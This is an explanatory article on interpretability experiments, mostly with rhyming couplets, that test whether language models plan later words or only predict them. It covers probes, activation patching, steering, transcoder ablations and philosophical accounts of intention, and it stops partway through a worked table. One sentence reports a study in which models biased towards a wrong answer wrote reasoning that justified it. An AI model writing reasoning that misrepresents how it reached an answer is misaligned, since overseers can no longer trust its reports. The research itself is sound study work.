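# Causal intervention tests that distinguish plans from predictive summaries in language models

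## How a language model writes a couplet, and how its internal states are read and edited

In a causal intervention test, researchers change a language model's internal state while it is producing text, then compare the result with what it writes without the change. The tests described here concern words the model has not written yet. Researchers can often tell from the internal state which word will come several words later, especially in text that follows a strict form. That state may be a plan, which shapes the words leading up to the later one, or a predictive summary, which only reflects what the context makes likely. Researchers can't tell which it is just by reading the state, so they edit it.

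Most of the experiments use rhyming couplets, poems of two lines whose last words rhyme. In *What's the Plan?*, a study of 23 openly available models, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that rhyme is convenient because general rules predict where the rhyming word will come and what it will sound like, but the words just before it do not determine which word it is. A couplet also has several words between the first line and the rhyme, where the effects of a plan, if the model has one, should appear.

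### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special characters such as the line break. Given the tokens so far, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The program can take the most probable token every time or draw at random according to the probabilities. Random draws can produce many different second lines from the same first line, so a single completion is weak evidence, and most studies report how often a result occurs. Maar and colleagues, for instance, sampled 50 completions for each first line in their test set.

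This procedure doesn't require the model to choose the end of a line before writing its beginning. The model could write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find roughly this kind of improvisation when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This couplet has become the standard example.

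| Part | In the carrot couplet |
|---|---|
| Rhyme cue: the last word of the first line | "it", in "grab it" |
| Newline: the line break before the second line | the break after "grab it," |
| Intermediate tokens: what the model writes between the edited position and the target | "His hunger was like a starving" |
| Target: the later word that an earlier state may represent | "rabbit" |

The target can be a single word or a rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with one another. "Habit" would have rhymed as well as "rabbit" did. Maar and colleagues work mainly with families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", whereas Lindsey and colleagues look for individual words.

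Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, number token positions relative to the newline, which is 0, with negative numbers before it and positive numbers after. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the comma and line break at the end of a first line are two tokens, so the rhyme cue is at position −2. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, they are a single token, so the rhyme cue is at −1. An edit at the newline therefore also alters the comma in Qwen3 and Llama-3, but not in Gemma-3.

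### Layers, the residual stream and attention

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model in Ma and Rui's study, has 62 layers. At every position it keeps a list of 5,376 numbers, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. The running total is the sum of the token's original encoding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. The "internal state" in these experiments is usually the residual stream at one position after one layer, which Ma and Rui write as $h_{\ell,i}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $i$.

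Each layer has two parts. One is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a network that works on each position separately. The other is attention, which carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working side by side. For the current position $i$, a head assigns a weight $A_{i,j}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, takes a transformed copy of the stream at each, and forms the weighted sum

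$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. A second learned matrix converts $r_i$ into the head's output, which the head adds to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. For example, a head could give nearly all its weight to the last word of the first line and pass on only how that word sounds.

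The model can therefore find the rhyme in the carrot couplet in more than one way. When it has reached "starving" and needs a last word, a head can copy the sound of "grab it" directly from the position of "it". Alternatively, a head in an earlier layer may already have copied the sound to the newline, where other layers may have turned it into a candidate such as "rabbit". A later head can then copy the sound or the candidate from the newline.

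Information moves only forward through the text and upward through the layers. If a researcher edits the newline at layer 30, the edit changes the newline's state from that layer upward, along with any later positions that draw on it in higher layers. The states at "it" and the newline's own states below layer 30 stay the same. The edit continues to have influence throughout the second line because every new token can attend to the newline. But new tokens can also attend directly to "it", and this alone may cause an edit at the newline to fail.

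### Reading a state

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states while the model itself stays fixed. Ma and Rui's probe multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the vocabulary:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The researchers had another model compose 1,200 couplets, cut off the second lines, and let the model under study write its own. They trained the probe on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write, then measured its accuracy on the other 200, separately for each layer and position. High accuracy shows that a simple formula can extract the rhyme word from the model's internal states, but the model itself may contain nothing that performs this extraction.

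The logit lens needs no training. A language model multiplies its final state by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The lens applies the same matrix to a state from a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The list often already contains sensible guesses, which later layers refine. Because the matrix is used to predict the next token, the lens works best for that token. At the newline the next token is "His", and the lens can miss information about "rabbit" if the model stores it there in a form the matrix doesn't decode.

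Transcoder features take far more work to obtain, and the most detailed claims about planning rest on them. Individual neurons in an MLP tend to respond to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen3 models, give the two steps as

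$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

In these formulas, $h$ is the input to the MLP, $f$ is an activation function, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output. The entries of $z$ are the features, and most of them are zero on any given text. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active and at the vocabulary items that its column of $W_{dec}$ makes more or less likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of later layers. They then traced the word "rabbit" backward through the features that contributed to it to produce a diagram called an attribution graph.

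A feature's label, such as "rabbit", describes only a topic. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the features behind apparent planning seem simply to represent the word and are not specific to planning contexts. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues use in their experiments is also active on the word "green" in all sorts of text. Evidence that such a feature is involved in a plan must come from where it is active and what it causes.

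The transcoder is also only an approximation of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced an 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest transcoder. The resulting model's most probable next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. For a single prompt, they can add a correction that makes the outputs agree exactly, but the two models may still reach that output by different steps. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues test by intervening in the original model. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

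### Editing a state

Activation patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. In one of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs, the prompts differ only in the last word of the first line, which is "fright" in one and "fear" in the other.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", and note how it completes the couplet.
2. Run it on the donor prompt, which ends in "fear", and save the state at one chosen layer and position.
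3. Run the clean prompt again. At the chosen layer and position, replace the model's own state with the saved one, and let the model calculate everything after that as usual.
4. Sample a number of second lines and count how many rhyme with "fear".

In one successful case, the prompt already included the words "and hoped that", and the model finished the line with "someone would appear". Ma and Rui repeat the procedure at every layer, with 20 samples for each pair of prompts. They also try two controls, a state of all zeros and a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, to check whether any disturbance would change the rhyme. The advantage of patching is that the model really produced the new state. But patching replaces the whole state, so it transfers everything else that differs between the two runs along with the rhyme.

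Steering adds something to a state and replaces nothing. To turn a line from rhyme family $s$ towards family $t$, researchers collect many first lines of each kind, record the states at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v_{\ell,i}^{(s \to t)} = \bar{h}_{\ell,i}^{(t)} - \bar{h}_{\ell,i}^{(s)}$$

While the model works on a new line from family $s$, they change its state at that place to

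$$h_{\ell,i} + \alpha\, v_{\ell,i}^{(s \to t)}$$

Maar and colleagues took 85 lines from each rhyme family. To get a vector that turns a line away from rhymes with "sick" and towards rhymes with "pain", they subtract the average state for the "sick" lines from the average for the "pain" lines. Lines on many subjects have little in common except their rhyme, so averaging should cancel most of the rest. (Their printed formula has sums where their text describes averages. Averages must be meant, since a sum over 85 lines would make the vector 85 times as long.) They add the vector at one token only, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and for each model and pair of families they keep the layer and position with the greatest effect. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Maar and colleagues set it at 1.5, as do Ma and Rui. Maar and colleagues report that 1 often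 works but that 1.5 or 2 is more consistent, and they suspect that the extra length makes up for error in estimating the vector.

In an ablation, researchers remove features from the model's computation and observe what it then fails to do. Hanna and Ameisen set the chosen transcoder features to zero and leave the rest of the computation running. They also do the opposite, multiplying the same features by five in cases where the model had given the wrong answer, and compare both results with those for randomly chosen features. Lindsey and colleagues hold a feature at a negative multiple of its normal value, which is harsher than removing it because it can make the model actively avoid a word.

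Suppress-and-inject weakens some features while strengthening others. At a single position in the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues turned down the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up the "green" feature, which they had found in a different poem. The name comes from Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested the procedure on four small open models. His version clamps all the features he has found for the natural rhyme at a strength of $-s$, adds one feature for another rhyme at $+s$, and repeats this at every position in the prompt. He tried eight values of $s$ from 0.5 to 100 because, as he notes, the original study documents no numerical strength. Hanna and Ameisen do something similar with whole rhyme sounds. At the end of the first line, they multiply the features for its rhyme by −3 and those for another couplet's rhyme by 7, values they chose by manual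 search.

Numbers this large warrant some caution because feature edits, though narrower than a patch, can put the model into states that no text would ever produce. In an experiment on antonyms in the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features at six times their ordinary activation, a strength they call unnatural.

Suppose a probe at the newline decodes "rabbit" before the model has written "His". If patching the state there or injecting a feature into it changes the last word, then that state can influence the ending, at least in its edited form. But the newline might still hold only the sound of "grab it", copied one or two positions forward. The model might have written "His hunger was like a starving" because "rabbit" was to follow, or it might have written those words anyway and then found a rhyme to fit them. A strong edit may also redirect the line from a position that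 the model doesn't rely on in an ordinary run.

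## What a predictive summary is, and why a readable future need not be planned

A reader who knows that "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" begins a couplet can guess that the next line will end in "rabbit", "habit" or something similar. The reader isn't planning the line. Language models are trained to make such guesses, one token at a time, so their internal states should contain information about later words even if they plan nothing.

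In its full form, the definition of a predictive summary is strict. Let the past be the tokens so far, and the future all the tokens still to come. An internal state $z$, which the model computes from the past, is a predictive summary if

$$P(\text{future} \mid z) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

A forecaster who had only $z$ would then predict as well as one who had the whole text. The whole text trivially meets this condition. A compact state can also meet it if it merges only pasts with the same implications for what follows.

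Real states usually keep less. A weaker version of the definition concerns one property of the future, $g(\text{future})$, such as the rhyme family at the end of the coming line:

$$P(g(\text{future}) \mid z) = P(g(\text{future}) \mid \text{past})$$

The state at the newline could meet this condition for the rhyme without containing anything about carrots. In a still weaker version, $z$ only allows a better guess about $g$ than overall frequencies do, and most decoding experiments establish no more than that. None of these versions depends on what the model later does with $z$.

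One complication is that the model itself generates the future text. If it always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the entire continuation. Any state that preserved the whole prompt would then count as a predictive summary, although a decoder might have to rerun the model to recover the continuation. A decoding experiment therefore measures how easily a particular kind of decoder can extract the future text from a state.

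### Belief states

Some sequences depend on facts that an observer can't see directly. The observer can still keep a belief state, a probability distribution over those hidden facts, and update it by Bayes' rule as tokens arrive. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden fact is which of the three steps comes next.

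Write the belief as a row vector $\eta$, with one probability for each hidden state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing $x$, the observer's new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives more weight to hidden states that make $x$ likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

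An observer who joins partway through gives each of the three steps a probability of one-third. Suppose the first token is 0. It could be the fixed 0 or a random bit that came out as 0, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. The observer now gives a probability of two-thirds to the fixed 1 coming next and one-third to the fixed 0. If a 1 arrives, the first token must have been the fixed 0, so the observer can be sure that the random bit is next.

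Shai and colleagues point out that three of the beliefs in this process lead to the same prediction for the next token. They differ in what they imply about the token after it:

| Tokens seen | Probability that the next step is the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
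| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last row, the observer is certain that the token after next is 0, although the next token is a coin toss. A probe on the observer's belief would decode that 0 two steps early, even though nothing has planned it and the token in between isn't chosen to lead to it.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this one. They calculated the ideal belief state for every input, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to it. In a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A two-dimensional slice of the model's 64-dimensional residual stream closely reproduced that fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre,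 so the fractal wasn't just a product of the fitting.

Their second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The model represented these states differently, even though predicting only the next token would not require it. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find this because no single layer contained the whole arrangement.

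Shai and colleagues' explanation is that a distinction with no bearing on the next token may matter several tokens later, and a model that has discarded it will then predict worse. Next-token training therefore normally produces information about the future. But the processes they studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so they expect any such representation to be compressed. They also didn't test whether the models perform Bayesian updates. A transformer has less need for a complete summary anyway, because attention gives later positions access to earlier ones.

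### Why a model would store information about later tokens

A language model predicts the next token at each position, but its state there can also help it predict later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the second, breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions.

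To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Normally, if the model makes an error at position 10 after attending to position 3, the correction also adjusts what it computes at position 3. They blocked this part of the correction and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never pushes it to store anything there for later use. How far it falls short of an ordinary model is a measure of pre-caching.

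They first tried a task for which pre-caching is clearly worthwhile. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and has to produce

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer model can calculate the sine of $10x_n$ at position $n$, where it is no help, and later add up ten stored values, which is far easier than calculating ten sines at once. Linear probes showed that the ordinary models stored each sine at its own position after the first layer. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. The ordinary model still stored the sines when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about nine in ten of them were then never needed.

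The results were different on English text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch with both ordinary and myopic training. The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 (lower is better) and the myopic model 3.40, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to store information for later. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain small models better, but when they fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found that pre-caching mattered more as size increased. Since the couplet experiments use models of up to 70 billion parameters, this growth with size is more relevant to them than the GPT-2 result, which is mostly of historical interest.

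In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identified a third source of such information, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because the feature is useful in some places, it will tend to compute it in others too. They traced the training signal behind the features of a model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. For squares that did not affect which moves were legal next, circuit sharing had a clearly positive influence, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.93 to 9.91 on their scale. The interval for pre-caching was 0.55 to 3.05, and the interval for direct next-move prediction included zero. Some of what a probe finds at a position may therefore be there only because the same weights are useful elsewhere.

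Pre-caching implies that the model will use what it has stored, but a plan must also influence the words in between. The sine task has no such words, since the model just stores a number and later adds it up, and nothing it does in the meantime affects the sum.

### What researchers have decoded

The first decoding experiments looked only a short distance ahead. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues took single states from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and transplanted them into an unrelated prompt. One such state came from the final "in" of "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model would continue with "New York". They trained the surrounding prompt, which consisted of ten learned vectors in place of words, to bring out the original continuation. This recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which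 guesses from pairs of adjacent tokens.

The design favoured success because the test included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and because the transplanted run also received the tokens in between. It had "New" in its context, for example, before it had to produce "York". Accuracy also rose sharply with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. A predictive summary should behave like this, since it can contain only as much about the future as the context determines. Pal and colleagues did not describe their finding as planning.

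Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did use the word. They looked at the state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and tried to predict six properties of the whole response:

- its length in tokens, and the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
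- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

Dong and colleagues trained probes, small networks with a single hidden layer, on eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes did better than chance on all six properties. They also worked, though less accurately, on datasets they weren't trained on, for instance when a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems was tested on another. The researchers define response planning as any case in which such a probe succeeds.

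By that definition, every predictive summary of a response is a plan. But several of these properties obviously depend on the question. A hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer than an easy one, and "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites a long reply. Random guessing is therefore too weak a comparison, because a classifier that saw only the words of the question would presumably beat it too. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and the models did much worse than the probes. The researchers attribute this to limited self-awareness, but it would also happen if the probe could read length from the model's state and the model never used that information. They acknowledge that the causal question remains open.

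Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, equate decodability with planning more explicitly. Under their "Decodability Hypothesis", planning exists at a given scale if information about content of that scale can be decoded before the model generates it. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe may infer plans that aren't there, and that a failure to decode doesn't rule out a plan.

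They took Llama 3.2 3B's internal state at paragraph breaks in text it had written, and used two methods to turn that state into a paragraph. The first put the state into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue writing. The second trained a linear map from the state to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and used a separate model to turn the embedding into text. They then measured how similar each resulting paragraph was to the one the model had originally written.

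| What the writer of the paragraph had to go on | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The state at the break, in a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
| The state at the break, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The state at the break therefore holds about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do. Most of that information is about the subject. With the linear map, 76% of decoded paragraphs were in at least a related general domain, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original. Predictions of an outline for the whole response were weaker still. Pochinkov and colleagues also decoded states in Gemma-2-9B from the tokens around a break between two paragraphs on different topics. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break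 and 0.48 at the break. They conclude that the model is relatively myopic and mostly attends to the current paragraph.

Ma and Rui added a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. Before turning to couplets, they trained the same kind of linear probe on ordinary text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a unigram baseline, which uses only each token's frequency, at any layer of the three models they examined. In the couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and the probes at the newline predicted it far more accurately than the Pile probes predicted tokens at that distance.

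Probes also did much better at the last word of the first line and at the newline than on the second line. Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the newline and the first token after it, at the layer where the gap was largest. In the Gemma-3 models, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

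The comparison with ordinary text shows that a word eight tokens ahead is not generally readable in these models. Ma and Rui infer that the models build representations of the future word selectively, in response to the demands of the couplet. But the last word of a couplet has to rhyme, so the context narrows it down much more than it narrows down a word eight tokens ahead in a news article. A model that only summarised its context would therefore produce the same contrast.

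*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the kind of text. It measures how much the computation before each output token reduces uncertainty about later tokens. For models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely govern each token, the reduction was mainly limited to the next few tokens. It remained large much further ahead for path-finding tasks.

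### Readable but unused

Hanna and Ameisen argue against inferring planning from decodability with a simple example. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens. When the model has reached 4, its state has to represent 4 in some form. The probe can learn to extrapolate from that representation to 10, three steps later, even if the model has computed nothing beyond 6.

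Similarly, a probe trained on enough couplets may learn that "night" is often paired with "fright". If a first line ends in "fright", the probe would then predict "night" from a state that contained only the sound of that word. This is easiest at the rhyme cue, where Ma and Rui expected their probes to do well because that word decides the rhyme scheme.

Even when the model itself has computed the information, later steps may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021) for the finding that probes can decode information a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that, in their own results, attention copies the rhyme to the newline but no later step uses it.

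Hanna and Ameisen tested the point on one of Dong and colleagues' tasks. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, which typically left 600 or more, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal the model would choose. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, were 0.6 to 0.7 at all layers but the first, similar to Dong and colleagues' results. The scores were close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

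They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they patched in the states from the last token of the second prompt, at every layer at once. If the information that the probe had found there determined the animal, the second story's animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. (They could not run this test on Qwen3-32B, which their software did not support.)

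The model could still attend to the rest of the first prompt when it wrote the animal. Hanna and Ameisen concede that several features might contribute, and that researchers would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. The experiment shows that a probe can read the choice of animal fairly well from a state that has little effect on it, but doesn't prove that the choice stays open until the last moment. Ma and Rui found a similar mismatch in couplets. Probes could read the rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each of the three families, but patching that state redirected the rhyme substantially only in Gemma-3-27B.

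## What a plan is, and which outcomes only a plan predicts

To count as a plan, a readable state must at least affect what the model writes later. In the story experiment, probes could read the animal from a state that mostly failed this test. Two studies, one by Hanna and Ameisen and one by Maar and colleagues, also require the state to affect the words in between. The two studies define "forward planning" and "backward planning" differently.

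### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in general as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Most earlier studies, they argue, searched models for a goal and not for any reasoning towards it. They say that a model given an input of $n$ tokens engages in latent planning if it has a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

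1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$.

Because $k$ is greater than 1, at least one token comes between the input and $t$. A context licenses a word if the word fits there, as "accountant" fits after "an" but not after "a".

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the representation of Austin also causes the model to write "is", the model doesn't meet the second condition, backward planning.

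The second condition also separates planning from the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues measured, which does not help to predict the next token. A plan to write "accountant" does help, because it makes "an" more likely as the next token.

Maar and colleagues start from weaker definitions and then add a stronger one, which they call successful planning.

| Term | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
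|---|---|---|
| Forward planning | A representation of the target causes the model to write the target at least two tokens later | A state at an earlier position encodes properties of the target |
| Backward planning | The same representation causes the model to write a context that licenses the target | The model uses the representation when it generates the intermediate tokens |
| Successful planning | No separate term, since both conditions must already hold | The representation plays a causal part in producing the target, and the intermediate tokens make the target more likely |

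Forward planning in Maar and colleagues' basic sense requires only that an earlier state encode something about a later word, so a predictive summary of the rhyme would qualify. What they call successful forward planning is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call planning. A report that a model "plans forward" therefore may or may not mean that the encoded information affects the output. Maar and colleagues' experiments measure successful forward planning by checking whether steering changes the rhyme.

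The two studies also differ over what the intermediate tokens have to do. "His hunger was like a starving" licenses "rabbit", but it licenses "wolf" and "dog" as well. Hanna and Ameisen concede that it is hard to measure whether a context licenses one word in particular or a great many. Maar and colleagues' condition is easier to measure. If $c$ stands for the intermediate tokens without an edit and $c'$ for those after an edit towards the target $t$, the condition is

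$$P(t \mid c') > P(t \mid c)$$

Researchers have to calculate these probabilities without the first line or the edit, because either could favour the target directly. Maar and colleagues do this with a regeneration test. They remove the first line and the last word of a couplet, then check whether the model still supplies the intended rhyme.

Neither definition is limited to poetry. Maar and colleagues point to experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote out reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the answer internally before it writes the reasoning that leads up to it. They call a plan implicit if it exists only in the model's internal states, as it would here, and explicit if the model writes it down.

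Both definitions are weaker than the everyday sense of planning. A model can satisfy them without comparing several routes to the target or ordering the steps, although Hanna and Ameisen's general description mentions both. A model could pass every test in the couplet experiments and still be poor at planning a journey. Maar and colleagues acknowledge an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot reason in a principled way. They reply that models could still plan in a simpler, heuristic way, and that shaping a line of verse doesn't require much more than that.

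The definitions also don't cover what happens when the line doesn't go as expected. If an awkward word makes it harder to end on "rabbit", a person who intends that ending will usually look for another way to reach it, while someone who only expects it may start to expect a different word. Philosophers of intention have studied this difference closely.

### The shopping list and the detective

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagines a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. The two lists can contain the same words. Suppose both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. His mistake is in what he bought, so changing his list to "margarine" would not correct it, whereas the detective should make that change because his mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia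 of Philosophy).

A probe that decodes "rabbit" at the newline doesn't show whether the model is planning to write the word or only predicting that it will. Researchers can test this by forcing the line in a direction that doesn't suit "rabbit". The decoded representation was more like a plan if the model changes the words that follow so that the line still leads to "rabbit", and more like a prediction if the model stops heading toward that word.

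Anscombe's detective writes things down after they happen, whereas a predictive summary comes before them. A closer match would be a detective who knows the man's habits, writes down in the morning what the man will probably buy, and corrects the list as the day goes on. Anscombe is also concerned with where the mistake lies, which an experiment on a language model can't measure directly. The experiment can measure what changes when the target and the text differ.

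Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes how people use plans, with the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't specify how he will get to the airport, so he still has to work that out. Together with his other plans, it also rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, which leaves a taxi or the bus after the meeting. A plan to end a line on "rabbit" would likewise leave the middle of the line open, while excluding phrases that "rabbit" couldn't follow.

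Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. He contrasts this with Donald Davidson's remark that a present intention about the future is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now knows. If an intention were only that, any relevant new information would reopen the question. Bratman's counterexample is someone who decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might choose differently if he were deciding afresh, but it can still be reasonable for him to go in, because reconsidering takes effort and may upset other arrangements.

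This stability has limits. Bratman says that someone who comes to believe he can't carry out an intention must reconsider it. So if a model gives up "rabbit" after the line has made the word unusable, that doesn't show it lacked a plan. A test is informative when the new words make "rabbit" less convenient but still possible to reach. A plan should then sometimes lead to an ending that a model starting fresh from the same words would not favour.

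### Four accounts of a readable target

Suppose researchers can decode "rabbit" at the newline and swap it for "habit". At least four accounts of the decoded state are possible.

On one account, the state is an unused trace. A probe can read it, but nothing that the model writes depends on it.

Another possibility is that the state affects only the final word. The model improvises "His hunger was like a starving" from grammar and subject matter, then uses the stored candidate when it needs a rhyme. For Hanna and Ameisen, this counts as forward planning but not backward planning.

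The state may instead be a forecast that the model uses for every token. If the forecast makes "rabbit" likely, words that often come before "rabbit" also become more likely, and the model can use this to predict the next token. Each word it writes is new evidence, so the forecast shifts as the line proceeds. Such a forecast is a predictive summary that the model uses, and it resembles the belief states that Shai and colleagues studied.

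If the state is a plan, the model selects intermediate tokens because they lead to the target, and it keeps the target when those tokens change. Words that fit a different ending don't change the target unless they make it unreachable.

The accounts predict different results from a swap. The last column below shows their predictions when researchers make the swap from "rabbit" to "habit" and then disturb the context by inserting words that suit "rabbit".

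| Account | Final word after the swap | Intermediate tokens after the swap | Result if researchers then insert words that suit the old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused trace | No change | No change | The swap makes no difference |
| State that acts only on the final word | Moves to the new target | No change | The new target still appears, but the words before it don't adapt to it |
| Forecast | Moves to the new target | Shift towards words that usually come before the new target | The new target becomes less likely, because the inserted words are evidence for the old one |
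| Plan | Moves to the new target | Shift towards words that lead to the new target | The new target stays about as likely, and the remaining words change to reach it |

If an edit changes the final word, that rules out only the unused trace. A change in the intermediate tokens also rules out a state that acts only on the final word, provided that the edit altered the target and not something else about the line, such as its subject. The forecast and the plan predict the same results in the first two columns and differ only in the third.

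The predictions depend on the swap taking effect, which may not happen if the model also gets the rhyme directly from the first line. The accounts can also be true of different couplets, or of different states in the same couplet. For example, the state that represents the rhyme's sound might be a plan, while the state that represents the particular word is a forecast.

### How a forecast changes the words in between

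Changed intermediate tokens can't distinguish a plan from a forecast, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at the newline the model gives the ending "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and the ending "habit" 0.4. After "His hunger" it will write either "was like a" or "was a". Lines ending in "rabbit" contain "was like a" with probability 0.8, and lines ending in "habit" contain it with probability 0.1.

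| Ending | With "was like a" | With "was a" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
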